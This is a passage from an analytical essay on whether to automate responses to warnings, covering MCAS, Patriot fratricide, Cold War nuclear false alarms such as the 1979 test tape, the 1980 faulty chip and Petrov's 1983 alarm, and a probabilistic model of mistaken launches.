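The designers of the automatic pull-up system put preventing mistaken responses first and accepted that it would miss some real emergencies. Acting at the last instant also reduces false alarms, since a pilot who is awake will normally have pulled up by then. The delay does no harm as long as the late pull-up still clears the ground, but a missile warning seldom allows a similar delay.

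Auto GCAS also guards against a fairly common threat. The F-16 fleet had two or three ground collisions a year before the system existed, so even a moderate rate of unwanted pull-ups could have been worth accepting. Reactor shutdown is the closer precedent for a rare catastrophe, and the case for automating it depends on needless shutdowns having only minor consequences.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

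Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous model and mounted them higher and further forward. According to a preliminary review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), this made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow when the aircraft was close to a stall or turning very tightly. Airliners do not normally fly in those conditions. To correct the feel, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It acted when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high.

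In the formula's terms, the base rate and the benefit of a correct response were both small. The aircraft needed MCAS to meet the rules on column feel, but tests after the crashes confirmed that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules with or without the software. False alarms were a much larger problem. MCAS used only one of the 737 MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so a single sensor that read too high could activate it in normal flight.

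Lion Air Flight 610 had a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated, and nobody detected the error. MCAS pushed the nose down soon after take-off. Whenever the pilots corrected this with the electric trim switch and released it, MCAS reset and pushed again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position, so the effect built up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column. The aircraft crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 led to four nose-down movements. The aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. All 157 people on board died.

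In principle, the pilots were on the loop and could have stopped MCAS. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure for a runaway stabiliser, but this did not prevent the second crash. Boeing already had evidence that pilots might react too slowly. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee's investigation found that Boeing never told the FAA, airlines or pilots about this result. It also found that in 2015 Boeing engineers had questioned the use of a single sensor. In 2016, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove all mention of MCAS from the crew manual.

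Boeing had also underestimated the harm of a mistaken response. The Indonesian accident report, quoted by AirInsight, found that Boeing's hazard analysis rated an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "Major", a category that did not require more rigorous analysis. MCAS began as a minor correction, but during development Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser further, which made it powerful enough to overcome the pilots.

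The corrected software compares both sensors and ignores a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column. In its final review, the FAA (2020) also required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure. These changes make mistaken responses rarer and less harmful, but MCAS is unavailable when the sensors disagree. The designers of Auto GCAS made the same trade-off from the start. Two sensors of the same type still give weaker protection than a satellite and a radar, because conditions such as icing could affect both sensors.

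### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American and allied Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles and probably destroyed them all. No Iraqi ballistic missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But Patriots also shot down a British fighter and an American one, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the system had classified one of the aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. According to SpaceNews, a Patriot battery also locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook it for an enemy battery and fired on it.

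The Board compared the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition flights over 30 days and gave the ratio of friendly to enemy objects as "4,000-to-1", though its figures give about 4,600 to 1. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports six more Iraqi missiles that the batteries ignored because of where they were going to land. Including them lowers the ratio to about 2,700 to 1, which still means that almost everything a Patriot radar could detect was friendly.

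This is the base-rate problem again. The batteries mistakenly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 flights, a low error rate of about one in 20,000. But because there were only nine missiles to engage, those two friendly aircraft made up 18% of the eleven targets the batteries fired on. The error rate per observation was even lower. With about 60 batteries in the field, the Board estimated that there were millions of occasions on which a battery might have observed a friendly aircraft, so an error rate of around one in a million was enough to cause deaths.

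Several failures made such errors more likely. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Communication links were weak, so a battery often could not compare its radar picture with those from other radars. The operating procedure was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained crews to trust the software, which encouraged automation bias.

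The Patriots may still have lowered total risk, since a single missile landing on a crowded base could have killed far more than three people. But the condition for automation is met only if the automatic procedure did better than one with more human control. The Board thought the design suited heavy missile attacks, in which crews would have no time to judge each target. In Iraq, the batteries engaged about one missile every three days, so automation probably added little to their chance of stopping a real one, but it did make firing on a friendly aircraft easier.

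The Board recommended giving operators more control over major actions, fixing the identification system, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The last two measures reduce false alarms without slowing the response. They would matter most in the future wars the Board expected, in which crews would face missiles and hostile aircraft at the same time.

### Four properties compared

Four properties account for much of the difference between these systems. The first is the harm of a mistaken response, which is *H* in the formula. The second is reversibility, which limits that harm. The third is independent sensors, which reduce the number of false alarms, and the fourth is real use, which lets engineers measure how often the system goes wrong and correct it.

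| System | Harm of a mistaken response | Can people reverse it? | Independent sensors | Real use to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown | About 11 days of reduced output | Yes, by restarting | One kind of signal can be enough | 464 automatic trips in the US since 2011 |
| Auto GCAS | Usually a spoiled manoeuvre | Yes, the pilot can override it | Switches off if it cannot verify its data | More than 600 F-16s, in service since 2014 |
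| MCAS before the crashes | Loss of the aircraft | In principle, but it kept reactivating | None: one sensor at a time | Too little before the first crash |
| Patriot in 2003 | Loss of an aircraft and its crew | No | Weak: poor identification and links | Exercises, then 30 days of war |
| Automatic nuclear retaliation | Possibly a nuclear war | No | Satellites and radars, if both must agree | No real attack |

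A system does not need all four. Reactors can trip on one kind of signal because a needless trip does little harm and operators can restart the plant. The Patriots could not undo a launch, but each mistake harmed only one aircraft. MCAS had the most dangerous combination because a mistaken response could be catastrophic, it relied on a single sensor, and pilots had little chance of overriding it in time.

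Nuclear retaliation lacks three of the four properties. A mistaken response would be catastrophic and irreversible, and no real attack has ever tested the system. It can have the fourth, independent sensors, if the state follows the two-sensor rule. Better engineering could strengthen that protection, but it could not make a mistaken launch reversible or its consequences small.

The lack of real use is a serious problem because testing alone did not make the other systems safe. Boeing had seen in a simulator what an unwanted MCAS activation could do, and the US military had learned from exercises that its identification system was unreliable. Each organisation fixed the problem, or received a formal recommendation to fix it, only after people had died. An automatic nuclear system might not survive its first mistaken response, so its designers would have to learn from false alarms that did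 not lead to a launch.

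## False alarms of nuclear attack from 1979 to 1995

Between 1979 and 1995, faults in NORAD's computers caused two false alarms of nuclear attack, sunlight on clouds caused a third, and a Norwegian research rocket caused a fourth. None led to a launch, because people disbelieved the warning or waited for more evidence. An automatic system would have launched in some of these cases, depending on where it got its data and how many kinds of sensor it required to agree.

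### Test data in the live system, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a mass Soviet attack of 1,400 missiles, according to a 2020 posting by the National Security Archive. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern as that of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It looked realistic because it came from software that simulated a Soviet attack, which NORAD had been using to test its computers. The simulation had crossed into the live system, which automatically passed it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

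NORAD never established exactly what caused the false alarm. After a four-month investigation, its commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion.

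NORAD's operators did not immediately recognise the data as false, but officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, noticed inconsistencies within a minute. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained why in his memo to President Carter, published in Odom and colleagues. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the infrared satellites had detected no launches and the radars had tracked nothing, although both were working.

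The Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference, which dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports three minutes of test data and eight minutes until NORAD was confident that there was no attack. According to a headline in the National Security Archive's 2020 posting, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "Attack Was Underway", which contradicts both accounts.

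Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces also went on full alert. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces had moved to a higher state of alert. Brown's account is probably more accurate because, although he had an interest in reassuring the president, he was writing in secret within two weeks of the event to someone who could check.

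Brown also assured Carter that the Pentagon had made a recurrence impossible by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning. Four months later, test data entered the system as real on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, the computer of a new West Coast radar, not yet in service, treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia followed a wrong instruction and set a switch that sent out test data as real. Better procedures had not prevented these errors, but they helped staff recognise them at once, because a general was supervising each test and everyone involved in the second had received 72 hours' notice.

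### The faulty chip, June 1980

The next serious alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980. Brown gave Carter a timeline in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), to which Hart and Goldwater add some details:

- At the start, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200.
- Within two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start the engines.
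- After six minutes, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles, labelled as detections by the early-warning radars.
- After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 submarine-launched missiles. It later showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.
- After 32 minutes, the Pentagon ended its Threat Assessment Conference. SAC ended its alert a minute later.

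Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, reports that about 100 B-52 crews started their engines, land-based missile crews went to a higher state of alert and submarines received notice. A White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown adds that the president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off. According to Borning, the whole alert lasted 3 minutes and 12 seconds, close to the two to three minutes that Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, says the staff took to recognise the error. Standing the forces down took much longer.

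The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off from Hawaii after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer had convened the Threat Assessment Conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But convening the conference also set off standard precautions, including preparing the aircraft for take-off. A fixed procedure continued after the reason for it had disappeared, even though people were in charge at every stage.

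The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in a small computer that sent NORAD's results to the other command posts. To test the lines, this computer constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some zeros with twos at random, and the system had none of the standard checks for transmission errors. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and stayed clear, so its staff could not see what the other command posts were seeing.

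Officers had three reasons to distrust the screens. The command posts also received data directly from the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. The number of missiles displayed did not build up as it would in a real attack, and the screens at different command posts showed different attacks.

NORAD kept the same equipment running to find the fault, and on 6 June the false warnings returned. Engineers had installed a program to catch the error, but it did not stop the false messages. SAC's crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. This time nobody called a Threat Assessment Conference, as Odom noted that day in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

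Brown told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers, though he still trusted the people. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real warning. Frequent false alarms can therefore raise total risk in two ways, by creating chances for a mistaken response and by making a response to a real attack less likely.

The repairs were more thorough than those of the previous winter. NORAD changed the format of its test messages so that they no longer resembled an attack, and gave its staff a screen showing what the other posts received. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. Now, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by congressional auditors at the GAO, describes a separate site where NORAD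 could test software without affecting the live system.

### The telephone call to Brzezinski

Many accounts of these alarms include a call that woke Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning. The story comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, later defence secretary, who wrote that he heard it from Brzezinski. In Gates's account, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, called to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. He was a minute away from phoning President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

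The date of the call is uncertain. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) places it on 9 November 1979, while Kimball's version of the article places it on 3 June 1980. Gates blames exercise tapes for the alarm, which points to November, and the National Security Archive accepted that date in 2012. But the other details fit June better. That alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and lasted half an hour, long enough for three calls. The screens showed first 200 and then 2,020 missiles, closer to Gates's figures than the 1,400 shown in November. Odom also wrote that he had monitored the conference on 3 June and found it "eerie".

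Gates or Brzezinski may have merged the two events. The story is still evidence that a senior adviser could believe a false warning that officers elsewhere had already begun to doubt. It is weaker evidence that the United States came within a minute of war, because Brzezinski could only have advised Carter, who would have had to make the decision.

### Sunlight on cloud, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in a bunker south of Moscow where the Soviet Union monitored its new early-warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. It gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

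Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed the probable cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite on duty, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 kilometres up, near the top of its long elliptical orbit. It viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, close to the edge of the Earth's disc. Soviet designers had chosen this angle to make the hot gas from a rising missile stand out, since sunlight reflected from the ground or low cloud would have to pass through a lot of air, which absorbs infrared light.

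This design failed for two reasons. First, there was probably high cloud over Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, and light from high cloud passes through much less air. Second, clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but around the autumn equinox the satellite, the missile field and the sun could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors and reflected concentrated sunlight into the sensor. As different clouds caught the light, the computer counted more launches.

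Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command, had to judge whether the warning was real. He later put the odds at 50/50, according to a case study by Chatham House. Several things made him doubt it:

- He expected an American first strike to be massive, and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles from a single base.
- No radar or telescope had confirmed the launches, although poor weather had made a visual check impossible.
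- He did not think the system could properly give its highest reliability rating under those conditions.
- He was an engineer who had spent weeks debugging the main computer, and he knew that the military had rushed the satellites into service.

Petrov reported the alarm as false, then had to wait to find out whether he was right. Forden and colleagues estimate that satellites gave Soviet leaders up to 30 minutes' warning, compared with 15 from radars, so radars could have shown whether an attack was under way only about 15 minutes after the first launch report.

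Petrov had no authority to launch Soviet missiles, although he is sometimes credited with refusing to do so. He assessed satellite warnings for the early-warning headquarters. The headquarters reported to the General Staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. A report that the attack was real could have led to a preliminary command, which would have made the chain of command ready to pass on a launch order. Chatham House adds that the Soviet Union is believed to have planned to launch under attack rather than on warning, which suggests that its leaders would have looked for more evidence than one satellite could provide.

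It is also unclear whether the satellite warnings had to pass through Petrov to reach the General Staff. Petrov recalled calls asking him for more information, so Forden and colleagues think the system may have sent the warnings to the staff automatically. Eric Schlosser, quoted by Chatham House, wrote that the General Staff had been alerted and that Petrov's job was to advise it. Chatham House, however, reports the general view that senior officials did not discuss the supposed attack at the time. If the General Staff received the raw warnings, Petrov's judgement was one of several checks. Forden and colleagues do not mention Soviet forces being readied.

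Much of the story depends on interviews Petrov gave years later, because the Soviet Union kept the incident secret until the 1990s. The physical explanation, that reflected sunlight caused the false alarm, has some independent support. In 1984, the Soviet Union began using an additional satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic, which viewed the American missile fields from such a different angle that sunlight could not reflect into both satellites at once.

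### A research rocket from Norway, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian early-warning radar detected it. Its early flight resembled that of a missile fired from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea, perhaps to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. Norway had notified Russia of the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

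This alarm went higher up the chain of command than the other three. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, describes the commander-in-chief, President Boris Yeltsin, opening his "nuclear briefcase" to prepare for a possible launch. Within minutes, the radar track showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

The radar had correctly detected a large rocket. The mistake was in judging the rocket's type and destination, and part of the Russian government already had the information needed to correct it. Chatham House treats the case as a lesson in sharing information, and notes that the misunderstanding arose even though relations with the West were friendly.

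Barrett and colleagues' best guess is that Russia has no time to decide how to respond to a submarine missile. Watching the rocket for a few minutes therefore meant accepting the risk that it was a missile and would land before Russia had responded.

### What an automatic response would have done

Suppose a machine had controlled the response in each case and launched as soon as its conditions were met. It could have acted on one sensor or followed the two-sensor rule. In 1979 and 1980, the result would also have depended on whether it took its data directly from the sensors or from NORAD's computers.

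| False alarm | Acting on one sensor | Acting only under the two-sensor rule |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979, test data | Launch if fed by NORAD's computers; no launch if fed directly by the sensors | Probably the same |
| June 1980, faulty chip | Launch if fed by NORAD's messages; no launch if fed directly by the sensors | Launch possible if fed by NORAD's messages; no launch if fed directly by the sensors |
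| September 1983, sunlight on cloud | Launch | No launch, because no radar confirmed the missiles |
| January 1995, research rocket | Launch, unless the machine waited for a predicted impact in Russia | Probably no launch, because Russian satellites watched American missile fields |

The stricter setting would have prevented a launch in 1983, because the reflection could not affect a radar on the ground. A second satellite of the same type would have been a weaker safeguard. According to Chatham House, Petrov checked readings from other satellites, and they matched the first satellite's.

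In 1979 and 1980, the source of a machine's data would have mattered more than the number of sensors it required. No satellite or radar had detected anything, so a machine connected directly to the sensors would have done nothing, even if it needed a report from only one. A machine that relied on NORAD's processed data could have responded to the false alarms whether it required one sensor or agreement between satellites and radars. A realistic test scenario has to imitate everything the warning system would report during an attack, probably including that agreement. The faulty chip produced missiles that SAC's screen attributed to radars, which would have satisfied the one-sensor rule. Because the chip put twos in different parts of the message at random, it might also have satisfied the stricter rule by chance.

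Another limit of the two-sensor rule is that agreement between sensors can confirm a launch but not an attack. The rule would probably have prevented retaliation for the 1995 rocket because Russia's satellites were not watching Norway. A satellite with a view of Norway would have detected the rocket's plume, and the two kinds of sensor would then have correctly agreed that a rocket was in the air. A Soviet training exercise on 15 March 1980 raised a similar problem for the United States. A submarine fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and the projected path of one was unusual enough for NORAD to call a Threat Assessment Conference. Those missiles were real, so two kinds of sensor could have confirmed them.

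Requiring a high confidence rating before launch would not have guarded against the false alarm in 1983, when the rating was at its highest, or the one in October 1979, when a single radar reported a falling rocket body with high confidence. In October 1960, a new radar in Greenland detected the rising moon, and the system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty. Borning observes that nobody had thought about the moon when specifying the system's behavior. NORAD went to its highest level of alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Such a rating reflects how closely a signal matches what the designers expected a missile to look like, and does not account for causes they never considered.

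Petrov's main reason for doubt, the small number of missiles, could be turned into a rule that the machine must ignore attacks of fewer than 100 missiles. Under this rule, it would not have launched in 1983 or 1995, but those are the two cases in which the two-sensor rule already helps. The false attacks of 1979 and 1980 contained hundreds or thousands of missiles and would have exceeded the minimum. The machine would also ignore a real attack in which an enemy used only a few missiles to kill the country's leaders and cut its communications, which Soviet leaders particularly feared in 1983.

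A machine could still have avoided all four mistaken launches if it had taken its data directly from the sensors and followed the two-sensor rule. It would also have dismissed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 faster than the officers did. But people know which comparison mattered only because the alarms happened. Before June 1980, SAC's instructions were to alert the bombers on any sign of attack, without comparing sources, and a machine built to follow them would have had the same flaw. The duty officers could compare sources anyway, because they could notice that the radars showed no attack without having foreseen a faulty chip.

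The stricter machine would also have been slower. In 1983, it would have waited about 15 minutes for the radars, half the longest warning Soviet leaders could expect. In 1995, it could not have responded in time to a real missile from the same place. A system strict enough not to respond to any of the four false alarms therefore loses much of the speed that automation is meant to provide.

### The dispute over near misses

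None of these alarms led to a nuclear launch, but people disagree about what that shows. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, called the problem "the catch 22 of close calls". Each incident can be read as evidence that the safeguards work or that the world has been lucky. Ford observes that defenders of existing nuclear forces tend to prefer the first reading and supporters of disarmament the second.

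American officials drew reassurance from the alarms. Brown told Carter in 1979 that the system corrected errors before they spread dangerously, and in 1980 that there was "no chance" of an irreversible action based on ambiguous computer data. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. Crews started the bombers' engines as a precaution, to save the aircraft, and senior civilian and military leaders would have had to take many more steps before sending the bombers to attack. Borning, a computer scientist who was far more worried about the warning system than Brown, reached the same conclusion about the alarms in both years.

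Sagan argued, in the National Security Archive's summary, that the same faults could have been much more dangerous at another time. If a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis, officials might have launched their bombers or done something worse. His argument does not depend on those particular alarms having nearly caused a war. He also thought that blaming a cheap chip or a misplaced tape let the military avoid asking why its system was so prone to false alarms. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained in 1979 of a "complacency" about false alerts.

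Unrelated events have coincided before. Borning writes that American commanders in Europe received four alarming reports on the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. Unidentified jets reported over Turkey turned out to be swans, and a report of 100 Soviet fighters over Syria came from a fighter escort for Syria's president. A British bomber reported shot down over Syria had broken down, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles was on an exercise. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the combination might set off NATO's war plan, which called for a single massive nuclear attack.

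An alarm in one country could also cause one in another. Pentagon officials saw no rise in Soviet readiness after SAC started its engines on 3 June 1980, but they would not rule out a future false alert starting a chain reaction. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already complained to Carter that the alarm of November 1979 was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. It may have been, but the danger Brezhnev described could still have been real.

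The Soviet record gives another reason not to rely too heavily on human judgement. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. Ground controllers had mistaken it for an American reconnaissance aircraft. They had more time than Petrov, and the pilot was close enough to see the airliner's flashing lights, yet people at several levels let the mistaken response go ahead. Leaders would presumably demand better evidence before launching nuclear missiles, but this disastrous failure of human checks occurred in the same armed forces, and the same tense month, as Petrov's alarm, the best-known case of such a check succeeding.

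A clean record over four alarms is also weak statistical evidence. If people wrongly approved a launch in one out of ten serious false alarms, the chance of getting through four without a launch would still be about 66%. If they did so in only one out of 100, it would be about 96%. The record therefore favours the lower error rate by a factor of only about 1.5, although the two rates differ tenfold.

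How well organisations corrected the faults is more informative than the lack of a launch, but the evidence on this is mixed. Both countries changed their systems, but Brown's assurance after the first alarm held for only four months, and the program written after 3 June 1980 failed three days later. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged an outside commission and warned against leaving the review to SAC and the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

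Sagan's reading is the better guide to the size of the danger, because survival under favourable conditions does not prove safety under worse ones. Both readings, however, give reasons against automating the response. Brown was confident because he expected "human safeguards" to catch the computers' errors, and he trusted the computers less after each failure. His argument therefore gives no reason to remove those safeguards. Anyone who thinks the world was lucky even with people checking the alarms has still less reason to let a machine respond to them, unless it can be shown to dismiss false alarms more reliably than people do.

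## How likely a false alarm is to cause a launch

A machine that replaced human judgement would have to dismiss every false alarm it received, so the number of alarms matters. NORAD released counts for 1977 to 1983, and several researchers have used them to estimate how often a false alarm might lead to a nuclear launch. Their estimates are very uncertain, mainly because no such launch has ever happened.

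### Alarms from 1977 to 1983

Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the yearly figures.

| Year | Routine conferences | Missile Display Conferences on possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
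| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Conferences on possible threats rose from 43 to 255 a year. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. Many alarms began with real missiles. According to a 1980 background note from Brzezinski, there were 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year. Duty officers quickly dismissed most of these alarms because the missiles were flying in harmless directions, but a few lasted long enough for bomber crews to go on alert.

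There were six Threat Assessment Conferences in seven years, or one every 14 months. None concerned a real attack, so a machine that launched nuclear weapons at every one would have launched by mistake six times. A machine that launched at every Missile Display Conference on a possible threat would have launched every two and a half days.

A designer would choose a stricter trigger, such as satellites and radars both reporting many missiles on course for the United States. In the earlier worked example, automation broke even only if a false alarm set off the machine less than once in about 5,200 years. With a Threat Assessment Conference every 14 months, the trigger could respond to only about one in 4,500 of these alarms. Six alarms are far too few to show whether any trigger meets that standard.

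The rate of serious alarms probably fell after 1980. At the average rate for the whole period, the chance of three years without a serious alarm would have been about 8%. Marsh reports that NORAD's commander would now probably not call a Threat Assessment Conference if a sensor site saw no launch. This change in procedure may explain the fall. Later figures might show whether the rate fell, but Barrett and colleagues note that NORAD has chosen not to release any since the mid-1980s.

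### From an alarm to a launch

Barrett and colleagues built their 2013 model to turn these counts into a yearly probability that the United States or Russia launches because of a false alarm. In the total-risk formula, this is *fq*, the number of false alarms per year multiplied by the chance of responding to one.

The model starts with a fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers use for nuclear power plants. The accident goes at the top, and the conditions that could produce it branch out below. In calm periods, three things must happen before a mistaken launch: a false alarm reaches the level of a Threat Assessment Conference, officers promote it to a Missile Attack Conference, and a leader decides to launch. In a crisis, an ordinary alarm that nobody has explained by the end of the decision time also counts as a serious one. The tree also includes a terrorist nuclear attack that resembles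 an attack by the other country, but this adds little to the risk.

The next step is to assign each type of alarm an average yearly rate, *x*. The model treats alarms as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently and at a constant average rate. The chance of at least one alarm in *t* years is then 1 − exp(−*xt*). For each route to a launch, the model multiplies the alarm rate by the probability of each condition the route requires. It then adds the rates of all the routes.

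For the crisis route, the model needs the chance that an alarm outlasts the decision time. If people take *y* minutes on average to resolve an alarm and have *w* minutes to decide, that chance is:

exp(−*w*/*y*)

The best guess for *y* is 3.5 minutes. The model's assumption is that one family of sensors is enough in a crisis. The United States then has about 20 minutes to decide how to respond to a land-based missile, and only 0.3% of alarms would remain unresolved that long. For a submarine-launched missile, it has 3.25 minutes, and 40% of alarms would still be unresolved. Russia has no time to decide how to respond to a submarine-launched missile, so every such alarm would still be unresolved.

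At the average rate for 1977 to 1983, the United States would have about eight alarms during a three-week crisis. If all of them looked like submarine missiles, about three would last longer than the time available to decide on a launch. If all of them looked like land-based missiles, the chance of even one lasting that long would be about 2.5%.

These results are sensitive to *y*, which ranges from one to six minutes in the model. Over that range, the share of submarine alarms that outlast the American decision time runs from 4% to 58%. A memo in Brzezinski's files describes a Threat Assessment Conference on two Soviet test missiles that ended after five minutes, when it became clear that they would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. A conference of that length would have missed a 3.25-minute deadline.

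The formula also assumes that an alarm nobody has explained for ten minutes is as likely to be resolved in the next minute as a new one. Alarms that last that long are probably the hardest to explain, so the formula may underestimate the danger when decision times are long. Barrett and colleagues suggest checking this assumption against real data.

The last step estimates the probability of events that have never happened, such as a leader launching because of a false alarm. The model starts by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It then uses Bayes' theorem to lower the estimate for each occasion on which the event could have happened but did not. The published article, as its Russian translation shows, gives the resulting distribution. After *n* such occasions, the density for an unknown probability *s* is:

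(1 + *n*)(1 − *s*)ⁿ

The average of this distribution is 1/(*n* + 2). Barrett and colleagues count one relevant occasion in a calm period, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, so the average chance that a leader launches is one in three. They count none in a crisis, so the average chance there is one in two. These high figures come almost entirely from the starting assumption. Yeltsin's decision not to launch in 1995 is just as consistent with leaders who would launch in one of every thousand such alarms.

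### What the model finds

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input from a range of plausible values. They took one crisis in 50 years as the most likely rate, counting only the Cuban missile crisis, and assumed that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. The table gives the yearly probability that either country launches by mistake. The preprint and the published article report the same results.

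| | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 90% interval | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

A probability of 0.02 a year means one mistaken launch every 50 years on average, and the median of 0.009 means one about every 110 years. If the risk is split equally between the two countries, the median gives each about 0.0045 a year, close to the 0.005 that the worked example assumed for one country with a human check. But the upper end of the 90% interval is 350 times the lower end.

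Half of the mean comes from calm periods, and this half depends little on the number of false alarms. If there are *x* serious alarms a year, there are 37*x* in the 37 years the model covers, and the average chance that an alarm is promoted to a Missile Attack Conference is 1/(37*x* + 2). Multiplying this by *x* gives a little under 1/37 promotions a year, unless alarms are very rare. With a one-in-three chance of launch, that comes to about 0.009 launches a year, close to the model's 0.01 for calm periods.

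The calm-period estimate therefore largely reflects the fact that 37 years passed without a promotion. Barrett and colleagues also point out that, oddly, a lower rate of false alarms makes each alarm more likely to be promoted in the model, which offsets much of the benefit of having fewer alarms. They assume that no alarm has ever been promoted, although they count the 1995 alarm as equivalent to a Missile Attack Conference. Including the 1995 alarm as a promotion would roughly double the average chance of promotion.

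The model can still roughly estimate the effect of automating the final decision. If a machine launched at every alarm that reached the level of a Missile Attack Conference, the chance of launch would rise to certainty, from one in three in calm periods and one in two in a crisis. The calm-period risk would triple to 0.03 a year and the crisis risk would double to 0.02, for a total of 0.05, or one mistaken launch in 20 years.

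This adds 0.03 a year, or 0.015 for each country if they share it equally. With the other figures from the worked example, automation would lower total risk only if a country expected a real attack more often than about once every 13 years. If leaders are more sceptical than assumed in the model, automation is even worse by comparison, because people would have stopped nearly all of those launches.

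### Failures to respond and long crises

Barrett and colleagues count only mistaken launches. By that measure, a country that never launched would have a perfect system, even though it would not respond to any real attack. The condition for automation also depends on *p*, how often a country responds to real attacks.

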